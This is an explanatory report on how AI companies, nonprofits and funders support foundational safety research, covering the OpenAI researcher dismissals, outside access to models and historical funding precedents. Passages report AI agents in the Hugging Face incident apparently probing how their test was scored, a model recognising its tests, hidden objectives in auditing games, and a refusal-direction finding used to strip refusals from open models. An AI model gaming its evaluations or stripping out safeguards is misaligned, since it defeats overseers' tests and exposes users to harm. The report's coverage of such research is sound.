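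OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved using Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

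The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem.

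OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Much of the disagreement is about whether the company's rules were clear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that nobody had run an investigation like the Hugging Face one before and that the company was still developing its policies as it went along. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear rule against revealing secrets but no clear rule about what its contact person may tell an investigator. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including one to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

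A similar dispute had arisen earlier, in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on that team, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two disputes don't prove that OpenAI uses leak investigations to remove critics. Safety researchers may talk to outsiders more than other employees do, and so break secrecy rules or come under suspicion more often.

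### The letter's case for open work

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues describe the freedom to talk to outsiders, under well-defined procedures, as a safety mechanism in itself. Neither advocates of separation nor the companies' defenders usually emphasise this. The letter argues that researchers inside a company see new risks before anyone else, then rely on outside experts to help them work out what to do. This requires frequent, frank conversation between people who trust each other, and employees will say less if they are unsure what they are allowed to discuss.

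Korbak's own work shows why insiders are hard to replace. He helped find the root cause of a drop in monitorability in models of Astra's class, which would have been very hard without access to their training. The letter also says that commitments across companies can succeed only if the people negotiating them talk a great deal with outsiders.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. If researchers reveal a new design, rivals may copy it, and in this case that could make models harder to supervise across the industry. The researchers themselves say the article in The Information undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. So even a company that cared only about safety would keep some designs secret and sometimes have to investigate its own safety staff.

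But a commercial company also wants to keep the same designs secret to stay ahead of competitors, and its researchers can't easily tell which motive led to a refusal. The problem is worst for research on monitorability, because a finding that a design is dangerous is hard to explain without describing the design. A theorist who studies learning in simplified networks would seldom have this problem.

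Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. This is one side's account of private conversations, but employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs, and who don't know exactly why, have good reason to be careful even if OpenAI acted in good faith. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, predicting less trust and less open speech whatever actually happened.

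Being hard to replace gives researchers some protection that does not depend on a company's promises. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers challenging executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. Brockman, for instance, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development after some researchers openly criticised the group. Curi attributes this influence to scarcity, since the companies need such people to keep building better models. Scarcity probably gives much more protection to someone whose work improves the next model than to someone whose theory may never do so. Prominence in their field did not protect the three researchers who were dismissed.

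### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The letter expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not stopped working with METR. On 16 November it announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models and safeguards from inside.

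The second fear looks better founded. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors have very narrow access. None of them can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. The company replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

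The publication terms are better than critics of corporate secrecy might expect. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm, so readers will at least be able to see where the gaps are.

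Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further in most respects. Under it, the company gives METR's staff office space, hardware and access to internal tools, and encourages employees to share information with them. But it withholds some kinds of information that it thinks are especially likely to leak, including model architectures. Both companies therefore withhold information about the subject that Korbak and Balesni most wanted to discuss.

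Most of this work is auditing, and the periods are short for anything else. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Goodfire's work is the closest to research, because its interpretability specialists will analyse models while OpenAI trains them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. If OpenAI extended that arrangement to two years and let the visitors choose their questions, it would create something like a foundational research post free of an employer's control.

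Also in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he blames on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The allegations, which have not been tested in court, concern how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, so even a ruling for Bonta would provide little evidence about the company's theorists.

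The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than 20 interviews, that researchers at both companies disagree with executives about how fast to develop AI. Some of the people Axios describes want to pause training new models, while others are convinced that humans can keep control.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

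DeepMind's founders sought much stronger protection than a share of compute. After Google bought the company in 2014, they spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One proposal was a structure common among nonprofits, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. A parent company has little reason to give up control of research it pays for, especially once that research looks valuable.

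DeepMind kept doing basic science after the failure. Two months after the report, it published the full method and code of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which two of its scientists later shared a Nobel Prize. But without a separate legal structure, the freedom to publish depended on Google's goodwill. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Some of those interviewed described a growing reluctance to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini look bad.

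Delaying publication by six months does little harm to a theory that took two years to develop. A rule against papers that make Gemini look bad could do much more harm, if researchers learn to avoid subjects that might reflect badly on it. Late in 2025, months after the report, DeepMind's interpretability team could still say publicly that its own methods had disappointed it. The new rules clearly don't block every unwelcome finding, though a disappointing research method is less awkward for Google than a flaw in Gemini would be.

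Anthropic built its protections into its legal structure. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. They can therefore fund unprofitable research without breaching their duty to shareholders, but the law doesn't require them to. Only shareholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

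Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) can't explain much of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, because OpenAI is now one too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group PBC among the defendants.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of Anthropic's directors, is more distinctive because its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. They could therefore replace directors who neglected its mission without losing money. That could matter a great deal in a dispute over whether to release a dangerous model. It would help much less when a manager wants to move a theorist to other work for a month, since the trustees are unlikely to hear of it. As under *Core views*, foundational research still depends on the support of the company's leaders, and if they withdrew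 it, the trust could intervene only through the board.

### Foundational work at a commercial company

For now those leaders evidently do want some of it. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on a shared workspace inside language models. The term recalls an old theory in psychology, in which the brain's many specialised processes work separately but share some information with all the others. Whether language models have anything similar is a question about how they work in general, so the paper counts as foundational research. It came from a company that was selling models at a rate of billions of dollars a month and preparing to list its shares.

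*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), an earlier paper by Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and others, shows how far such work can be from any product. It examines how one of Anthropic's models determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The task is harder than it looks because the model receives text in chunks of varying length and never sees the individual letters. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in its internal activity. It represents the line width in a similar way and rotates one curve against the other to work out how much room is left. It then checks whether the next word will fit. The researchers confirmed this account by finding strings of characters that disrupted the model's count.

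Claude's ability to break lines isn't a selling point. The researchers chose the task because it was simple enough to understand almost completely, and because a model that counts this way may well represent other quantities similarly.

These papers refute the claim that a company under commercial pressure can't do foundational safety research. They don't show how much of it Anthropic does, or what happened to proposals it turned down. Such papers also benefit the company whatever their content, because they attract talented recruits and support its reputation for caring about safety. Interpretability has practical uses too. Anthropic's researchers used it to find that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was recognising its tests. An equally deep result implying that the company should not train its next model would be a harder test of its commitment, and the papers on workspaces and line breaks contain no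 such result.

### What a closed team can show

Nearly everything known about these teams comes from reports of changes, such as a company closing a team or having a researcher escorted out of the building. A team that continues its work for another year isn't news, and the company has little reason to announce it. Published cases therefore make protection seem to fail more often than it does, and nobody can correct for this without knowing how many teams continued without being reported on.

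Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, and found that only three of ten contributors to a December 2023 post about the Superalignment team's grants were still there. That is a severe loss for one group, but judging its effect on the company's research as a whole would also require knowing how many safety researchers stayed and how many OpenAI hired afterwards.

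OpenAI did hire some safety researchers after it closed Superalignment, the team best known for general safety research. Korbak and Balesni joined, and Wang returned in 2025. Balesni worked on the science of misalignment, and he and Korbak studied monitorability, so the company was still paying for such research more than a year after the closure. In its statement on their dismissal, OpenAI also pointed to its publications on monitorability and to tests it had released for others to use. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning and led similar research there, so some of Superalignment's programme moved to a competitor. This was bad for OpenAI but did not necessarily set the research back.

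A safety team may keep its name, head and budget but still lose research time as its members spend more of each year on the next release, and no outsider would notice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of gradual loss, with a few more weeks going to repairs each year and no announcement.

Tracking projects would give better evidence than tracking teams. Someone could list what the Superalignment researchers were working on in May 2024, ask each researcher what became of it, and check which projects led to a paper, at OpenAI or elsewhere. Most of the researchers are easy to find, and many now work for other organisations. But some may have signed agreements not to discuss unpublished work, and the projects OpenAI dropped are the most likely to be unpublished.

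## What researchers lose outside the companies

A researcher who leaves an AI company can take her ideas with her but loses access to the models, training records and computing power she used to test them. How much that matters depends on what she studies. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the Université de Montréal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry if they want to study the most advanced models. Transformer also reports that some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

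### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that outside testers need: access to the model, information about it, and time. It divides access to the model into three levels. Black-box access lets a tester send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access lets the tester inspect everything in the model and retrain it.

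Testers judge a finished model, but researchers who study how models learn also need to know how developers made it, so the table divides access into finer categories. Its last column covers open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Part of access | Research that needs it most | Can open-weight models stand in? |
|---|---|---|
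| Use of a released model | Most experiments on behaviour | Yes, and outsiders can also rent closed models |
| Internal weights | Interpretability | Yes for general questions, no for claims about one closed model |
| Unreleased models | Work on failures that appear first in the most capable systems | No |
| Training runs and their data | Experiments on how training shapes behaviour | Partly, since a few developers also publish their data |
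| Records of real use | Studies of how people use AI and what it does to them | No |
| Compute | Experiments on training, interpretability of large models | They save the cost of training a model from scratch |
| Daily contact with people who train models | Work that depends on unpublished know-how | No |

Work on proofs and definitions needs the least access to models. A theorist can prove that a training method doesn't rule out deceit without using a model, though she might choose more realistic assumptions if she talked regularly with people who train them. Resolution's programme would need more access later, when someone has to test its ideas on a large model.

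Interpretability researchers can't work through an ordinary API, but they can download an open-weight model and examine every part of it. They may even learn more about models in general than an interpretability team at a company, which usually knows one family of models very well. If the same mechanism turns up in models from five developers, it is probably not a quirk of one company's training.

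Open weights also let researchers keep using a model after newer ones have replaced it. Charnock and colleagues note that other people can repeat a test only if they still have access to the same model. A company may withdraw a rented model halfway through a two-year project, but researchers can keep a model they have downloaded.

Real use is much harder to study from outside the companies. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model behind an API may lack the guardrails and extra training of the product that the public uses, so an outsider who tests the API may be studying something different. The public collections of conversations are old or heavily aggregated. Open-weight models don't help, because a researcher who downloads one still can't see what other people do with it. Researchers can recruit their own participants, but Bo and colleagues found that access to participants was the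 third-largest obstacle to such studies, after time and money.

The value of daily contact is harder to measure, but spending on computing gives some indication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Outsiders presumably never hear about most of the experiments that failed, while a researcher inside the company can save months by talking to a colleague who remembers them.

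### How far open models trail

Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed models scored as well as today's best open ones. On its general index of capability, the delay has averaged four months since January 2026, but it varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and open models were about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of furniture assembly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and another open model, Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models popular with businesses.

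These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything available to the public. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, outsiders with open-weight models are seven to ten months behind its staff.

A delay of that length hardly matters for work on a general theory of how models learn. If the gap stays where it is, a researcher with a two-year project will finish it with open models better than the best closed ones were when she started. The delay matters more for a failure that appears first in the most capable systems, because companies would have been selling models with that failure for months before it appeared in an open one.

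### Recent results and the access behind them

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, measured how much different resources help someone examine a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to examine it, and varied how much access each probe had to the model's internals, how many queries it got and how large it was. Then they looked for combinations that gave equally good results. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an outsider can make up for missing access by running more queries.

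Whether more queries and computing can make up for a lack of access to a model's internals depends on the task. In one task, a probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped more than access to the internals. This is expected because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 queries give about a fifth of the error that four do. Access to the internals was decisive in another task, where a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Seeing one internal layer was also crucial for detecting lies by four open-weight language models, while more data and computing helped modestly.

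The researchers didn't need a company's help to do the study, but it would have been difficult to do from outside on a closed model, because they needed every level of access to compare them. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily check whether the results hold for the models that companies sell.

Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game that Anthropic's researchers ran in 2025. A team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that the trainers had hidden in it, but a team limited to an API did not. With so few teams, luck or skill could explain the difference, though the result agrees with the newer study. A nonprofit could run the same game by hiding an objective in an open-weight model.

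By contrast, nobody could have investigated July's attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI's help, because OpenAI had the records of what its agents did. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could describe what had happened but couldn't rerun the model under altered conditions to find out why, as a foundational study would have required.

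Researchers outside the companies can study many of the same general questions, but some findings require access to a company's own models. Gurnee and colleagues needed access to the internals of a Claude model to explain how it breaks lines, though outsiders could have asked the same question about an open-weight model. A university could also study monitorability in general, but it couldn't have found the cause that Korbak helped find in OpenAI's models.

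### Automated alignment researchers

A study from August 2026 shows how much outside researchers can now do and what limits they face. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, assigned AI agents to correct faults in other models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

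The researchers scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. A model that starts at 0.6 on a test and rises to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. They combined the tests for each failure with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 per cent, and a method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero.

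Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had suggested methods for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

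The evidence that these methods preserved the models' other abilities is also weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A method failed the check only if the drop was statistically significant, and the test had so few questions that a loss of roughly 11 to 13 points could go undetected. A company would need a better check to sell such a model.

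Most of this work was cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960. If each agent also had its own H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, rented for the full run at $4 an hour, that would add $960. Ten failed runs would cost about $19,000. This leaves out the literature searches, the monitoring and some longer runs on larger models. Even so, the 28 human researchers, at $150 an hour for up to eight hours each, may have cost more than the agents and chips together.

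An outside group with a modest grant could have done the main experiments, because the target models were all open-weight, anyone could rent Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released the software. Outsiders do need a very capable model to run the agents. Unless an open-weight model is good enough, they depend on a company's closed model, which they can't inspect or retrain when an agent behaves oddly.

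In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent. That set had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. Only an insider could make that comparison. From published sources, Chen and colleagues could compare the set only with the data for older open models, which used about 300,000 to 1.4 million examples.

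This result calls for caution because the agents were improving the model's score on the same automated audit used to judge them, and no one tested whether the improvement would survive further training. But it addresses the important question of whether a weaker model can help align a stronger one, and researchers could not have used an open-weight model to show that the method works on a model about to go on sale.

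The part that required the company's unreleased model ran for about two and a half days. That suggests a cheaper arrangement than having companies employ everyone who works on such methods. A nonprofit could develop a method on open-weight models for a year, then spend a few weeks at a company testing it on an unreleased one, though the company could refuse.

The approach also favours research on failures that can already be tested. The agents could work quickly because each failure already had public tests. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, or to failures so new or rare that nobody has a test for them. Cheap automated researchers would help someone working on sycophancy much more than someone still trying to define what she wants to prove.

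### A large grant and a company's compute bill

Resolution's $160 million grant is very large for a safety nonprofit, and Resolution hopes it will put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the leading companies. By comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

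Spread over 181 days, $5.93 billion is about $33 million a day, so the whole grant would have paid for five days. Anthropic's spending then grew to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If two thirds of that still went on training, research and internal use, the grant would have paid for just over two days.

Those figures explain why no nonprofit trains frontier models, but they overstate the disadvantage nonprofit theorists face. Most of Anthropic's research compute goes to models it intends to sell. A fairer comparison would use the share its foundational safety researchers receive, which the company doesn't publish.

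If Resolution receives the full grant, spends it evenly over three years and uses half of it for compute, it would have a compute budget of about $27 million a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at a rate of $11.9 billion a year on training, research and internal use. If its foundational safety researchers received about 0.22 per cent of that, they would have as much as Resolution. Anthropic may well give them more, but if it gives them less, researchers who moved to Resolution would gain compute.

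The assumptions matter. Part of the grant depends on hiring and on how much compute the work needs, and Resolution will pass some of the money to other researchers. A company probably also pays less for computing. But a nonprofit's researchers don't compete with customers for chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic shares a single pool of compute across all its work, and that customers want more compute than it has.

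Epoch AI says that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, so a fixed grant quickly shrinks relative to what the company spends. This hurts researchers who need to work near the frontier, but it doesn't affect those who study small models as long as they can afford enough chips.

### Getting a method into a model

Methods developed outside the companies do reach products. One example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as rewards for the language model. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of answers.

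It does this by comparing the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself. If training has multiplied the probability of the preferred answer by *a* and that of the rejected answer by *b*, the method treats *a*^β/(*a*^β + *b*^β) as the model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the first answer, and adjusts the model to raise it. The setting β controls how far the model drifts from the copy. At the start *a* and *b* are both 1, so the estimate is 50 per cent. With β set to 1, if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the estimate rises to 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80 per cent.

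The Stanford researchers could test direct preference optimization (DPO) on models of up to about six billion parameters, so they didn't need a company's help. Meta then used DPO to train its Llama 3 models, which it released in 2024 and built into its own assistant. When Anthropic's automated researchers worked on power-seeking, 95 per cent of their proposals used preference optimization, mostly DPO.

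A developer would want DPO because it removes a complicated step from a process that companies already used to make their products more helpful. The Stanford researchers didn't need to persuade anyone to care more about safety. Their success is therefore encouraging for outsiders who have a cheaper way of doing what companies already do, but much less so for those whose method would slow training or make a model less useful.

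In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues, most of them outside the companies, examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. The researchers needed only open weights to find this simple, general explanation of an important behaviour.

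Chen and colleagues' agents made a small model resist disguised harmful requests by editing this pattern and giving the model further safety training. A company has therefore used the idea in research, but there is no public sign that a major developer uses it to strengthen refusals in a commercial model. One may do so secretly, since companies reveal little about their training. But they have a good commercial reason not to use it, because customers dislike models that refuse harmless requests. The discovery has been more immediately useful to people who want to remove refusals from open-weight models.

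Outside researchers can also influence products through their papers, which company researchers read. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run of their system, the best score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. This was a single comparison, and some of the literature comes from companies, but it suggests that published work helped without anyone having to meet the people who wrote it. A theory can influence developers this way only if they can turn it into something to try, and Resolution and RESI may have to do some of that work themselves.

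### Access without a company job

Several arrangements give outside researchers part of what they lack, mostly money and computing power, which are the easiest things to provide without revealing secrets.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created the Alignment Project, a fund that awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million in 2025. UK AISI says recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for using models through APIs, and help from its alignment researchers. A £1 million grant would cover the estimated $19,000 cost of Chen and colleagues' main experiments more than fifty times. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the fund's supporters, along with public bodies and charities.

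OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million. It said that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders can pursue independent and conceptual work. This is largely accurate at present, partly because the companies decide who may use their models. The gift was also small for OpenAI, which spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to TechSpot, or $7.5 million about every three and a half hours.

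Nvidia's October 2026 pledge to donate compute to British universities could ease their shortage of computing power. A university group with enough chips can retrain a large open-weight model as often as it likes and publish what it finds, all without an AI company's permission. But it would still lack access to unreleased models and to records of how people use AI models. Donated compute is therefore most useful to researchers who study how models learn or work internally, and least useful to those who study users.

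Access to the models themselves is more restricted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever see training data, a model's internals or even basic documentation of its training, and that developers decide what each evaluator gets. Government testing institutes in the US and Britain have had deeper access before some releases. But Charnock and colleagues found that Britain's institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run tests prepared in advance, but it is hardly enough to investigate an unexpected result.

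European rules may improve access somewhat. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to clarify that word. The highest would include white-box access and comprehensive information about the model. But the code concerns risk evaluations, so a university could not rely on it to study how models learn.

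Companies have legitimate reasons to limit outside access to their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help someone work out its size and design, and that an evaluator who visits several companies may carry secrets between them. To reduce these risks, a company could keep the weights on its own machines and let outside researchers run approved tools on them and receive the results. This would suit interpretability research well if the researchers could choose their own tools and keep using the same model for long enough.

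Sharing usage records is harder, because the conversations belong to people who didn't agree to take part in a study. Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide standardised access to this data and to receive legal protection if they do, since the records might reveal harms for which customers could sue. Without that protection, companies have little to gain by sharing the records.

Fellowships come closest to providing everything at once. The one behind the automated-researcher study gave participants an early, unreleased version of a model and colleagues who knew how Anthropic had trained it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from the same programme, presents an agent that reduces safety failures such as flattery and political bias, with code that anyone can use. But a fellow who wanted to spend two years on a theory would still need somewhere to go when the fellowship ended,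 and she would lose access to the unreleased model.

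## Applied pressure on basic research in other fields

AI safety is too young for anyone to know what happens to a theory after 30 years, or to a laboratory whose owner loses patience with it. Defence, telecommunications and medicine have much longer records. In each of them, someone increased or reduced the pressure on basic researchers to be useful, and other people later tried to work out the effect.

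### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, the US Congress barred the Defense Department from spending that year's money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" (*Public Law 91-121*, 1969, Section 203). The rule, which became known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, came during the Vietnam War, when many people thought the armed forces had too much influence over university science. The department wasn't selling anything, but it now had to ask its mathematicians how their work would serve the military, much as a product manager might ask a theorist at an AI company how their work would serve a product.

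Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, to find out what the department had done. GAO reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970) that the armed services and two defence agencies had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434.

| Organisation | Projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
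|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent, of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Most of that money had already gone to the researchers or was paying for work in the department's own laboratories, so the department cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. GAO warned that a single year's figure understated the loss, because most of the projects had received money for several years, some for more than ten, and many would probably have continued.

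Reviewers usually rejected a project because a civilian agency could do it or because it was too far from any application. The Air Force dropped a study of whistling swans meant to prevent collisions with aircraft. The Navy stopped paying for research on tooth decay, since most sailors wouldn't serve long enough to benefit. The Army gave up a project on Riemann surfaces, a subject in pure mathematics, after supporting it for 16 years. Five Army laboratories had originally accepted that project while noting that it didn't directly apply to their needs. A general theory of how AI models learn would have more obvious uses than Riemann surfaces, but it might be just as hard to defend to someone who wanted to know which model it would improve.

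Whether a project survived depended a good deal on who explained it and who reviewed it. The Defense Department never defined "direct and apparent", and officials told GAO that nearly any project could be made to sound relevant with the right wording. The Navy's reviewers had a category for projects that broke the rule as described but would comply with a rewritten title or objectives. A special Air Force team rejected 88 astronomy projects, but one senior official reinstated 73 of them because he thought the team didn't know enough astronomy to see the applications.

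According to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970), the department also applied the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law didn't cover. But Grant Hansen, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, told the magazine that the doubtful projects added up to far less money than the budget cuts the Air Force had to make anyway. The Air Force used section 203 mainly to decide where those cuts should fall. The law thus gave managers who needed to save money a reason to cut the least applied work.

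Congress replaced the strict wording a year later with a requirement for a "potential" relationship to a military function, which the Secretary of Defense could judge for himself. The government also asked for a larger budget for the National Science Foundation to take over some of the abandoned work. Physics Today reported early in 1970 that many campus researchers welcomed the prospect of less military influence. GAO finished its review too soon to find out how many of the 434 projects found another funder, so its figures for what the department gave up don't measure the loss to science.

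### ARPA and early AI research

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) disqualified no research under the Mansfield Amendment, though writers on the history of AI often blame the amendment for ending the agency's most generous period. ARPA was founded in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and reported directly to the Secretary of Defense. As the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains, this kept it independent of the armed services. It also kept ARPA's research fairly basic, because building finished systems would have intruded on the services' work.

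ARPA's computing office opened in 1962 under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively. It gave large multi-year grants to a few universities. A programme manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA. One project at MIT received $2.3 million a year, about a third of which paid for AI research with few specific objectives. For ten to 15 years the leading AI researchers could work essentially without regard to immediate applications, although the military funded them and Licklider had justified AI as a help to military command.

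That freedom shrank after 1969. According to the National Research Council, demands for interim reports and tangible results grew, although ARPA's funding of AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "even diminish much". The council gives two causes for the growing demands. Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the computing office, set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, which invited more scrutiny. The Mansfield Amendment then required him and his successors to justify AI research by its immediate military use.

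But ARPA had begun to change before the law passed. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and had pushed the agency towards research that would make a military difference. He said that section 203 repeated the criteria they were already using. Its main effect was to make ARPA write down the military relevance of each project. GAO found that ARPA interpreted the law generously, and doubted the military relevance of a group of its behavioural science projects. One of these projects concerned how people used the ARPA Computer Network, which later grew into the Internet.

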